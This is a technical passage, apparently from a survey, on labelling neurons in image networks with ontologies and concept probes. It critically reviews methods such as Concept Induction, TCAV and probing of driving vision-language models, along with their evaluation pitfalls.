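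The hierarchy affects the score only through these masks, since the formula is still IoU. Suppose a neuron's mask has 1,000 pixels, with 400 on cats and 400 on dogs, and the dataset has 1,000 pixels of each animal and no other animals. The IoU is 400 / 1,600 = 0.25 for both cat and dog. The mask for animal has 2,000 pixels, so its IoU is 800 / 2,200 = 0.36 and the neuron is named "animal".

Massidda and Bacciu applied this to late layers of AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet, three convolutional networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched a neuron by IoU were general ones derived from the hierarchy. Some of these may duplicate matches with more specific concepts. For example, if cat is the only feline in the dataset, feline and cat have identical masks and therefore identical scores.

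They also proposed recall as a second score, the share of a concept's pixels that fall inside the neuron's mask, to avoid penalising a polysemantic neuron for also responding to other things. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the best labels by IoU were house (0.10), shelter (0.04) and building (0.03), while the best by recall were bandstand (0.63), pavilion (0.57) and shed (0.47).

Recall favours narrow classes. If the children's masks don't overlap, the parent's recall is the average of the children's recalls, weighted by mask size, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Recall is therefore useful for listing the things a neuron responds to, but it can't identify the right level of a class hierarchy.

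### Groups of related neurons

Massidda and Bacciu also used WordNet to look for groups of neurons across layers. They linked two neurons if one came before the other in the network and their concepts were similar enough. The similarity measure combined the concepts' positions in the hierarchy with how often the words occur in text. They call each connected group a circuit.

One circuit in AlexNet had 27 neurons that matched six concepts: clothing, garment, trouser, sweater, shirt and jersey. To find out whether the network used these neurons, Massidda and Bacciu removed them and measured how often the correct scene was among the network's top five predictions. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for clothing stores, 6 for gift shops, 5 for dressing rooms and 3 each for fabric stores and closets. It fell significantly for only a small number of scenes.

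For comparison, they removed only the neurons matched to jersey. Accuracy on clothing stores then fell by 5 points, and the most affected scenes included hardware stores and castles. The smaller effect is unsurprising because they removed fewer neurons. Removing 27 neurons with unrelated labels would have been a better control. Still, the losses were mostly in scenes where one would expect clothes, which is some evidence that the network uses these neurons to recognise those scenes.

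Massidda and Bacciu also trained a direction for each concept in each layer and tested whether a small push along a direction in one layer increased the activation along a direction in a later layer. In ResNet-18, a push along the direction for vertebrate increased the activation for placental mammal at about 87 per cent of the positions showing placental mammals. When they randomised the concepts, the push had no effect on average.

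This result is weaker evidence for a hierarchy inside the network than it may seem. Most vertebrates in everyday photographs are probably placental mammals, so the two directions were learned from nearly the same pixels. The directions would probably be similar even in a network with no general representation of vertebrates.

### How Concept Induction chooses a label

Concept Induction relies on description logic, a family of restricted logics in which a program can always decide whether a statement follows from the ontology. These logics build complex classes from simpler ones. For example, "∃contains.Road" is the class of images that contain at least one road, and the symbol ⊓ means "and". Concept Induction takes an ontology, a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples, and searches for a class expression that is true of every positive example and no negative one, or as close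 to that as possible.

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, tried this on three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones. They treated the scene labels as if a network had produced them. They used the SUMO ontology, which has about 25,000 general terms. Annotators had listed a road, a window and a building in every outdoor picture. Of the ten expressions the program returned, some repeated these annotations, such as "contains a road", and others used more general classes missing from the annotations, such as "contains a transitway".

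Another expression was "contains a self-connected object", which in SUMO means any object that is all in one piece. It was a valid answer because SUMO places roads under this class. But two of the indoor pictures showed shelves, which are normally in one piece too, so the expression reflects how SUMO classifies things more than any visible difference between the pictures.

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) extended the method to individual neurons. They used ResNet50V2, a convolutional network that already knew ImageNet, and trained it further on 6,187 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects. The network learned to distinguish ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, bedrooms, streets and skyscrapers, with an accuracy of 86 per cent on validation images. They then labelled the 64 neurons of its last hidden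 layer as follows:

1. Run 1,370 ADE20K images through the network and record every neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron, take the images that reach at least 80 per cent of its highest activation as positive examples and those that reach at most 20 per cent as negative examples. Leave out the rest.
3. Match the name of each annotated object to a class with the same spelling in a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia.
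4. Let ECII, a fast but approximate Concept Induction program, search for expressions that separate the positive from the negative examples.
5. Rank the expressions by coverage and use the best one as the label.

Coverage is the share of examples that an expression sorts correctly:

coverage(E) = (positive examples that fit E + negative examples that don't fit E) / all examples

Neuron 0 got the label "building" and neuron 1 the label "crosswalk". For neuron 49, ECII returned "footboard ⊓ chain", which applies to images that show both a chain and the footboard of a bed. Annotators had listed the two as separate objects, and ECII combined them.

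Coverage is the same as accuracy, so it has the same weakness when positive examples are rare. If a neuron has 10 positive and 990 negative examples, an expression that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99. This may explain why all the published coverages lie between 0.96 and 1, even for labels that later failed badly. For example, "paper towels and jar" had a coverage of 0.999 for neuron 60, but when Dalal and colleagues found 87 new images with these words, none of them activated the neuron.

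### Testing the labels on new images

Dalal and colleagues tested each label by searching for it in Google Images and running the results through the network. They used 80 per cent of the images for a first test, which confirmed a label if at least 80 per cent of those images activated the neuron. For neuron 1, 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7 per cent) did so. They also measured how many of the images found with other neurons' labels activated the neuron.

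| Neuron | Label | Activated by images for this label (%) | Activated by images for other labels (%) | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | building | 89.0 | 72.3 | yes |
| 1 | crosswalk | 88.7 | 28.9 | yes |
| 20 | fire hydrant | 5.7 | 13.2 | no |
| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table | 88.5 | 16.4 | yes |
| 43 | central reservation | 95.5 | 85.0 | yes |
| 49 | footboard and chain | 88.9 | 66.7 | yes |

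Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated on any image. Of the other 50, 20 had a confirmed label.

The test was lenient. It probably counted a neuron as activated whenever its activation was above zero. The table captions give the threshold as 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, but *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) reports the same percentages for any activation above zero. Neuron 43 activated on 85 per cent of the images for other labels, so an average wrong label would also have passed.

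Dalal and colleagues used the remaining images for a stricter second test. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks a neuron's activations from all images and checks whether those for its own label tend to rank higher. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed at the 5 per cent significance level, 18 of them distinct because two neurons shared the label "skyscraper". "Footboard and chain" passed, with a mean activation of 2.63 on its own images and 1.67 on the others. "Building" failed, with means of 2.08 and 1.81.

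The label "building" may have failed mainly because of the test's design, rather than the neuron's behavior. The comparison images included those found with "skyscraper" and "edifice", and a skyscraper is a building, so even a neuron that responded perfectly to buildings would have appeared to make many errors. A program could have prevented this by using the ontology to remove every image of a more specific class from the comparison set.

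### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

Dalal and colleagues labelled the same neurons with two other methods. CLIP-Dissect doesn't need annotated images. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to choose the best label from 20,000 common English words. For the second method, they gave GPT-4, a language model, the names of the objects in the positive examples and in a small selection of negative ones, and it proposed objects or scenes that set the positive examples apart. They put all labels through the same two tests.

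| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that also passed the second test | Distinct labels after both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude from these results that Concept Induction performs best, because it produced the largest number of different labels. But GPT-4 found a suitable label for more neurons. Variety is an advantage only if the neurons respond to different things. If five neurons respond to bathrooms, a good method should give all five the same label.

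Neuron 49 illustrates the problem. GPT-4 labelled it "bedroom", and 96 per cent of bedroom images activated it, compared with 36 per cent of the images for GPT-4's other labels. The figures for "footboard and chain" were 89 and 67 per cent. "Bedroom" seems to describe the neuron much better, although the comparison is not exact because each method had its own set of other images. "Bedroom" is also a plausible label because bedrooms were one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise.

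ECII had little chance of finding this label. Dalal and colleagues gave it only the objects in each image, not the type of scene. To infer a bedroom from a footboard, a program would need a relation such as "is usually found in". A pure class hierarchy contains only "is a kind of" relations, and a footboard is not a kind of bedroom.

For neuron 1, GPT-4's label "street scene" did about as well as "crosswalk". The neuron activated for 92 per cent of the "street scene" images and 30 per cent of the others. Photographs of streets without crosswalks would help to decide between the two labels.

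People also tend to prefer GPT-4's descriptions to ECII's. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues showed 265 participants two sets of photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and asked them to choose the more accurate of two descriptions of how the sets differed. Participants chose GPT-4's description over ECII's in 63 per cent of cases, and a human one over ECII's in 83 per cent. For the bakeries, ECII listed objects but did not identify the type of scene. GPT-4 also made mistakes, such as including "public transport" in a comparison of beauty salons with forest paths. The descriptions were of sets of images rather than neurons, so the experiment tested whether they make sense to people, not whether they match what a network's neurons respond to.

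### How often a neuron fires without its concept

Someone who wants to use a neuron to detect buildings needs to know how often it fires when there is no building. Dalal and colleagues call this the error margin, the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron. They measured it at four thresholds, from any activation to 60 per cent of the neuron's maximum. They also measured it for groups of neurons with related labels, counting an image only if it activated every neuron in the group.

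The table shows some results for the Google images. The second column gives the share of images with the concept that produce any activation, and the remaining columns give the error margins. All values are percentages.

| Label (neurons) | Images with the concept, any activation | Images without it, any activation | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk (1) | 88.8 | 28.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
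| footboard and chain (49) | 88.9 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 17.1 | 4.4 |
| building (0) | 89.0 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| building (0 and 63) | 80.2 | 43.4 | 12.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| skyscraper (22) | 99.4 | 54.9 | 21.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| skyscraper (22, 26, 54 and 63) | 80.6 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

Stricter thresholds and larger groups both reduce false alarms, but they also miss more images that show the concept. The four skyscraper neurons together miss about 19 per cent of skyscrapers even at the lowest threshold, while neuron 22 alone misses less than 1 per cent. The tables don't show how many images are missed at higher thresholds, where the error margins are low.

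Dalal and colleagues mistakenly interpret the error margin as the chance that a detection is wrong. For neuron 62, labelled "buffet", the margin at the 20 per cent threshold is 12.4 per cent, and they infer that at most about that share of its detections are wrong. But false alarms can far outnumber hits when a concept is rare, as they did for the monarch butterfly neuron. If 10 of 1,000 photographs showed a buffet and the neuron detected all ten, it would also fire on 12.4 per cent of the other 990, or about 123, so 92 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

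To check whether the margins hold for other images, Dalal and colleagues had crowdworkers add missing labels to 1,050 ADE20K photographs and repeated the measurement for 33 labels. The error margin at the 20 per cent threshold was lower on ADE20K for 28 of them. For the two building neurons together, the share of false alarms at any activation fell from 43 to 11 per cent, perhaps because the Google comparison images included skyscrapers. But the margin at the 20 per cent threshold rose from 6.8 to 16.4 per cent for crosswalks and from 12.4 to 25.8 per cent for buffets.

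Dalal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the margins carry over, partly because of significance tests for each label. At the 60 per cent threshold, 23 labels showed a significant difference between the two collections, and they counted these as confirmed. But their full results show that for 11 of the 23 the error margin was higher on ADE20K, the opposite of what they had set out to confirm. The network had also learned from ADE20K images, so a completely new collection would be a harder test.

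### Missing annotations, noisy classes and rival labels

A reasoner can use only what the annotators recorded. When Sarker and colleagues compared photographs of markets with photographs of warehouses and workrooms, one answer was that the market pictures contained a "sentient agent", SUMO's general class for beings such as people. One warehouse picture also showed a man driving a forklift, but its annotations didn't mention him. With complete annotations, this answer would no longer have separated the two sets. CLIP-Dissect avoids this problem because it compares words directly with the images.

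The ontology can also lead to odd answers. In another comparison, "contains no furniture" was not enough to separate warehouses from workrooms, because SUMO does not classify a shelf as furniture. In the neuron experiment, matching names by spelling also added noise. For example, the word "stretcher" can mean a bed for carrying patients or a bar between the legs of a chair, and the same ambiguity affects the image search used to test the label. The neuron labels include "tap and crapper", "left foot and mouth" and, for two neurons, "manhole and left arm".

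Although two million classes were available, nearly all the labels name specific objects, and general classes such as furniture or vehicle are absent. One likely reason is that photographs of whole scenes contain many objects. Almost every indoor scene has some furniture, so "furniture" can't separate a neuron's positive examples from its negative ones, whereas a rarer object can. The hierarchy therefore contributed much less to the neuron labels than to the warehouse example.

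Several expressions often fit a neuron about equally well. For neuron 1, "crosswalk" had a coverage of 0.994 and "bushes, bush" had 0.993. With no more than 1,370 examples, the difference is at most two images. Bushes turned out to be a poorer label, since only 48 per cent of the new bush images activated the neuron, but there was little sign of this in the coverage scores.

Neuron 29 responded to more than 80 per cent of the images for each of three labels: "lid and soap dispenser", "faucet and flusher" and "potty and flusher". Together they suggest a bathroom, which was also GPT-4's label. Neuron 43 responded to 96 per cent of the images for "central reservation" and 99 per cent of those for "mountain", so it may respond to outdoor scenes in general. Looking at all of a neuron's best labels can therefore be more informative than choosing one, especially if the ontology has no class for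 what they have in common.

Dalal and colleagues tested only one layer of one network, and they point out that information may be distributed across several neurons. In their data, for example, only 6 per cent of fire hydrant images activated neuron 20, which was labelled "fire hydrant". But a linear classifier they trained on the activations of all 64 neurons distinguished images with fire hydrants from images without them with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

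## Training probes to detect ontology concepts

The linear classifier that detected fire hydrants from the activations of 64 neurons is an example of a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the activations of an unchanged network. Researchers can also train one probe for each concept in an ontology and pass the probes' predictions to a reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from the ontology's rules. The main difficulty is that the probe also learns from labelled images. An accurate probe may have learned the concept during its own training, even if the network does not represent it, or it may rely on something that usually accompanies the concept.

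### How a probe combines neurons

Suppose one neuron fires on cars and cats, and another on cats and dogs. Neither is a good car detector, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives one:

| Image | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe finds such combinations automatically. It converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

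p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for images with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The concept vector is the direction of the weights, scaled to length 1:

v = w / ‖w‖

For example, if w = (1.2, 0, 1.6) and b = −3, an image with activations (2, 0, 1) gives 1.2 × 2 + 1.6 × 1 − 3 = 1, so p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Dividing w by its length, 2, gives the concept vector (0.6, 0, 0.8).

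The concept vector distinguishes images well, but it doesn't always point in the direction the activations move when the concept appears. In the table, adding a car to an empty scene raises only the first activation, but the probe also gives the second neuron a negative weight because it has to exclude cats. Pushing the activations along this vector would therefore add some of the signal for cars and remove some of the signal for dogs. This matters whenever researchers use a concept vector to change a network's activations.

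The number of neurons a probe needs depends on the network and the concept. *HINT* (2022) trained animal classifiers on between 10 and 80 per cent of a layer's neurons, starting with those that contributed most, and used the classifiers to locate birds in photographs. Accuracy rose steadily with more neurons in ResNet50 and Inception v3, but only slightly in VGG16, where a small share of the neurons was nearly enough.

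### Probes that output a mask

A probe for a whole image predicts whether a pedestrian is present but not where. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained probes that mark the concept's location, which allows a direct comparison with Network Dissection. They first apply a threshold to each neuron, as Network Dissection does. The probe then combines the results at each position:

M(x, p) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · Bₖ(x, p))

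Bₖ(x, p) is 1 if neuron k exceeds its threshold at position p of image x, and 0 otherwise. The probe applies the same weights at every position. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge the result to the size of the image, compare it with the annotators' mask, and adjust the weights to reduce the error at each pixel. Errors count for more at pixels that show the concept, since otherwise the probe could achieve a low error on small objects by predicting an empty mask.

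Network Dissection is the special case in which one neuron has all the weight. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts needed several neurons, and that one neuron often helped detect several concepts.

### The TCAV score

A concept vector can also help to test whether a network's output depends on a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter for the class zebra, they would proceed as follows:

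1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and train a linear probe to separate them in one layer. Its concept vector v points towards the striped images.
2. Run photographs of zebras through the network. For each one, compute the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the layer's activations, which gives the effect of a tiny increase in each activation.
3. Multiply the gradient by v, element by element, and add up the products. A positive sum means that a small step along v would raise the zebra output.
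4. Compute the share of the zebra photographs with a positive sum. This is the TCAV score.

In symbols, if hₖ(a) is the output for class k as a function of the layer's activations a:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v

TCAV = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

With the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a gradient of (1, −2, 0.5), S is 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.0, so this image counts as positive. An image with S = 0.001 would count just as much, because the score uses only the sign of S.

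A high score can arise by chance. When the output before conversion to probabilities is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, as it usually is for the last hidden layer, its gradient with respect to those activations is the same for every image. Any vector, even a random one, then scores exactly 0 or 1 unless it is at right angles to the gradient. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random images and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Researchers also commonly train vectors for random "concepts", which separate one random set of images from another, and check that the real concept's scores differ from theirs.

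This test rules out scores that depend on a lucky choice of random images, but it doesn't show that the vector represents stripes. If most of the striped images also show grass, the vector may point partly towards grass, and every repetition will have the same flaw. The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny steps, so a larger intervention could have a different effect.

### Passing the results to a reasoner

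De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, trained a probe for each of 11 concepts in an ontology. They call their probes mapping networks. Some have a single neuron, which makes them linear probes, and others have layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons.

Their images are simple drawings of trains on photographic backgrounds. The trains vary in the number and length of their wagons and in the shapes inside them. A wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, for example, and one with only other shapes is a freight wagon. An ontology defines kinds of train in these terms, including three artificial types:

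- Type A is a war train or an empty train.
- Type B is a passenger train or a long freight train.
- Type C is a rural train or a mixed train.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a separate convolutional network to recognise each type, using 25,000 images per network. All three reached about 99 per cent accuracy. Training used only the labels for the type, not the rules or labels such as "freight train".

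They expected a network to contain mainly the concepts relevant to its task. A concept is relevant if, in some situation, learning that it applies makes it possible to infer the output class. For example, if we already know that a train is a freight train, learning that it is long lets us infer that it belongs to type B, so the concept "long train" is relevant to network B.

With 1,000 labelled images per concept, the probes were usually most accurate for relevant concepts. The probe for trains with a reinforced car was most accurate on network A, where the concept is relevant, and the probe for rural trains was most accurate on network C. No network yielded an accurate probe for open-roofed cars, which are irrelevant to all three types. Whether a train has a long wagon was hard to detect in network B, even though the concept is relevant there. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest that the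 network didn't need this concept because it could use long train and passenger train instead.

The researchers also searched for the smallest set of activations a probe needed to be accurate. In network A, 2 of about 10,500 activations were enough to detect empty trains with 99.4 per cent accuracy, and 4 were enough for war trains. Detecting freight wagons took 453 activations in network A and 2,374 in network B. So even within one network, some concepts are concentrated in a few neurons while others seem to be spread over hundreds.

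The reasoner uses the probes' results as facts about the image. In one example, network B classified a train as type B, and the probes indicated a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train. The reasoner then looked for what de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a justification, a minimal set of facts and rules that implied the network's output. It found that a train that is both long and freight is a long freight train, and that every long freight train is of type B.

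De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested the justifications on 1,000 images for each network. All the justifications for an image relied on correctly detected concepts in 85.5 per cent of cases for network A, 94.2 per cent for B and 90.6 per cent for C. These figures measure whether the stated facts are true of the image, not whether the network used them. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite stress that a justification is a plausible account of how the network might have reached its output. Network B could have classified the train by some other cue, and the reasoner would have produced the same justification. Checking whether the probes' results contradict the ontology is a separate use of logical rules.

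### Which layers hold which concepts

Training a probe for every concept in every layer is slow, since a single probe can take dozens of minutes. In *Ontology Concept Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Ponomarev and Agafonov looked for patterns that would shorten the search. They trained nine networks on the same train drawings, one for each combination of three designs (a small custom network, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and the three types of train. They then trained the same two kinds of probe that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had used on the activations of different layers.

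For most concepts, probe quality rose from layer to layer to a single peak and then fell, with some irregularities. Concepts close to the network's output class in the ontology usually peaked in the last few layers, while some simpler concepts peaked earlier. In the ResNet-18 trained to recognise type A, probes for "has an empty wagon" improved up to layer 14 and then got worse, while "empty train" remained easy to detect in later layers.

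This fits the ontology's definitions. A train with one empty wagon and one loaded wagon is not an empty train, so the network has to combine information about all the wagons. After that, it no longer needs to record whether at least one wagon is empty. But the decline doesn't prove that the information has disappeared, because a larger probe might still recover it. Ponomarev and Agafonov found that their larger probes were better than the linear ones.

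The pattern led to a faster search. It starts with the concepts closest to the output class and looks for each remaining concept only at or below the best layer for the concept it helps to define. In the ResNet-18 example, the search found the best layers after training 23 of 50 possible probes.

General classes may also become easier to detect in deeper layers. In *HINT*, classifiers for broad classes such as "mammal" became more accurate towards the output. We shouldn't expect every concept in an ontology to follow the same pattern across layers. "Has an empty wagon" is a component of a definition and the network can discard it after use, whereas "mammal" is a class that contains many of the things the network has to recognise.

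### How training data change the results

Probes are trained on labelled images, so a probe may be inaccurate because it had too few images or too many wrong labels. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) measured these effects on eight image classifiers, using five kinds of probe, including two linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. The classifiers covered everyday objects, clothes, scenes, birds, German traffic signs and the train drawings. For the traffic signs, they wrote an ontology based on an international convention, which defines features such as a stop sign's octagonal shape and red background.

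For concepts relevant to a network's task, probe accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at about 200 training images. With 250 images, the probes reached on average 97.3 per cent of their highest measured accuracy. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more images and still performed significantly worse, so collecting more labels will not always make a poor probe accurate.

Wrong labels reduced accuracy more. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues randomly reversed 20 per cent of the training labels, accuracy fell by an average of 9.3 per cent relative to its original value, which would take a probe from 90 per cent accuracy to about 82 per cent. Performance worsened sharply when they reversed more than 30 per cent of the labels.

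In the bird collection, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the labels for 11 properties, such as a yellow belly, and found that 18.2 per cent of the originals were wrong. In 93.4 per cent of these cases, the property was labelled as visible when it was not. Training on the original labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 per cent, more than reversing a larger share, 20 per cent, at random. When most errors go in the same direction, a probe can learn a different concept. For example, if annotators label buses and trucks as vehicles but forget cars, a probe may learn to detect large vehicles.

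In tests on the traffic signs and trains, training the probes on images that the network had already seen in training made no significant difference to their accuracy on new images. Enlarging the networks gives a probe more activations to sort through, but it raised probe accuracy in the same two settings by up to 1.8 per cent on average. Shrinking the train networks lowered it by 3.9 per cent.

### Traffic scenes in vision-language models

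The train drawings come with a complete ontology, but they are much simpler than images of streets. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) examines models that answer questions about traffic scenes. In a vision-language model, a vision transformer turns the image into activations, a small network called a projector converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model produces the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues tested five models, one of them in two versions, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters and small enough for the computers in cars.

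They created their images in CARLA, a driving simulator, so that they could change one thing and keep everything else in the scene the same. They tested four kinds of concept, each in two ways:

- **Presence:** whether there is a pedestrian or a traffic barrel.
- **Count:** how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four.
- **Spatial relation:** which of a truck's blinkers is on, and on which side of the road a pedestrian is walking.
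- **Orientation:** whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is moving to the left or right.

The objects were between 5 and 50 metres from the camera. For each distance and each possible answer, there were 400 images for training the probes and 50 for testing them. The test scenes came from a simulated town that was not used to train them.

An image produces far too many activations to store for every layer, so Theodoridis and colleagues averaged them over all positions. This discards the layout of the scene, so the average may indicate a lit blinker but not which side it is on. For spatial relations and orientation, they also averaged the activations from the left and right parts of the image separately and gave the probe both averages. A probe that works only with the separate averages relies on the arrangement of the activations. Separate averages can still miss information that depends on a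 finer arrangement.

They corrected the accuracies for guessing:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If accuracy is rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, 75 per cent on a question with two answers and 60 per cent on a question with five answers both become 0.5.

Linear probes on the middle or late layers of the vision transformer detected the presence of objects up to 20 metres away almost perfectly. They did worse at 30 to 50 metres, where objects look small. At 30 metres, a pedestrian takes up about 49 by 92 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 image, and a barrel only 34 by 43. Accuracy partly recovered in the language model. In Ovis2.5, one of the models tested, corrected accuracy for pedestrians at 50 metres rose by 32 per cent between the first and last layers of the language model, perhaps because the question indicated what to look for.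 Counts followed a similar pattern but were harder to detect.

The blinker results show that information can change form within a model. In the vision transformer, probes on activations averaged over the whole image performed close to chance. With separate averages for left and right, corrected accuracy at 5 metres reached about 85 per cent in Ovis2.5 and 73 per cent in another model, Qwen3-VL. Within one or two middle layers of the language model, the accuracy of probes on whole-image averages jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at short distances. The language model seems to have computed which blinker was on from the layout and then encoded the result directly. At 20 metres or more, too little information remained for this.

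Orientation did not show the same jump. In Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, the layout of the vision transformer's activations indicated the direction of a nearby bicycle well, but the language model did not turn this into a strong direct signal. Probes for a pedestrian's walking direction were poor in most layers, though for a car this direction can matter as much as the pedestrian's presence. One model had received extra training on spatial tasks and another on driving, but neither differed much from the rest.

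### Encoding the answer but getting it wrong

Theodoridis and colleagues also asked each model the questions directly and compared its answers with those of a probe on the language model's last layer. The table shows the percentage correct for Qwen3-VL and a third model, InternVL3.5. The objects were 5 metres away, or 10 metres in the question about the side of the road. Guessing would get 50 per cent right, or 20 per cent on the counting question.

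| Question | Qwen3-VL: answers | Qwen3-VL: probe | InternVL3.5: answers | InternVL3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 94.0 | 95.7 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
| Is there a traffic barrel? | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.6 |
| How many barrels are there? | 88.0 | 97.6 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Which blinker is on? | 100.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| On which side is the pedestrian walking? | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
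| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 45.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 40.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 79.0 |

InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing on the blinkers, although a linear probe could read the correct answer from its last layer almost every time. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure: the model encodes the information but answers wrongly. In a perceptual failure, a linear probe cannot read the information from the last layer. The pedestrian's direction is the closest example of a perceptual failure in the table. The distinction is useful to engineers because a better vision transformer could help with a perceptual failure, while a cognitive failure may require better training in connecting images with words.

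Some cognitive failures may be due to wording. Theodoridis and colleagues counted only the model's single most likely word. If a model divides its probability among several versions of "none", a wrong answer such as "one" may have the highest probability. In many cases, a simple classifier that considered a few related words together closed most of the gap between the model and the probe. In others it didn't help, so there must be other causes too.

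To test whether the models use the directions the probes found, Theodoridis and colleagues added them to the language model's activations while it described an image. In the pedestrian test, they pushed the activations from "person" towards "no person". The description then left out the pedestrian in 94 to 100 per cent of valid cases, depending on the model, while the rest of the description remained accurate. Changing one pedestrian into two worked in 74 to 98 per cent of cases for five of the six model versions.

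The exception was DriveFusionQA, the model trained for driving, where the change from one pedestrian to two succeeded in only 3 of 38 cases. Its activations contained good information about the count, so the model may hold this information but hardly use it. But a better choice of layer or strength might have changed the result. The success rates are somewhat generous, because Theodoridis and colleagues tried five strengths for each image and counted a success if any of them worked. Pushing the activations along random directions of the same length would show how often a description changes for other reasons.

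### Does the probe read the concept from the network?

An accurate probe may compute much of a concept itself, for example by combining edges into a wheel detector when the network never combined them. A network can't add information about an image that isn't in the pixels, so a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data could recognise pedestrians from the pixels alone, or from any layer that preserves the information in them.

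One response is to limit the size of the probe. A linear probe can only add and subtract activations, so it cannot carry out a long computation. If it succeeds, the network already represents the concept in an easily readable form. But researchers disagree about how strict the limit should be, as de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the most accurate probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information present. The two sides are partly measuring different things, because a large probe is better for finding out whether the information is present and a small one for finding out whether it is easy to read.

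Even a linear probe can memorise its training images. The traffic-scene probes for the yes-or-no questions in the language model had up to 4,096 weights per output and 800 training images. With more weights than images, a linear probe can normally fit any set of labels, including random ones, so only its accuracy on new images is evidence of what the network represents.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Working with language models, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, trained a probe to predict these labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the network represents.

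For images, the random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across photographs, because a probe could not predict a label chosen at random for each new photograph. In the bird collection, each of the 200 species could be given an arbitrary "yes" or "no". A probe might predict these labels well by identifying the species and applying the label it learned for that species. It could detect yellow bellies in the same way, by learning which species have them. A high score for yellow belly would therefore be convincing only if it clearly exceeded the score for the arbitrary labels.

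Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained network with the same layout but random weights. If the probe does equally well on both networks, training the network did not produce the information. This control is particularly important for simple visual properties, because random layers often preserve colours and coarse shapes. If the probe does better on the trained network, training made the concept easier to read, but the network may not use it.

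A linear model trained directly on the pixels gives a similar baseline. In the 2025 study, such a model averaged 84 per cent accuracy on the traffic-sign concepts but only 52 per cent on the train concepts, where guessing gives 50. A probe accuracy of 90 per cent would therefore be much stronger evidence that a network represents a concept in the train case than in the traffic-sign case. For the trains, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also made a more demanding comparison, with convolutional networks trained on the images to recognise the same concepts. With the same number of labelled images, the probes were usually more accurate, especially when labels were scarce, so the main network had evidently already learned some of what is needed to recognise the concepts.

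None of these controls rules out that a probe detects something that tends to occur together with the concept, rather than the concept itself. A likely example is the probe for long trains in the train study, which did well on network C although length is not relevant to type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explain that most trains of type C in their images are long. The network may therefore have learned to detect length, or the probe may have detected type C and used it to predict length.

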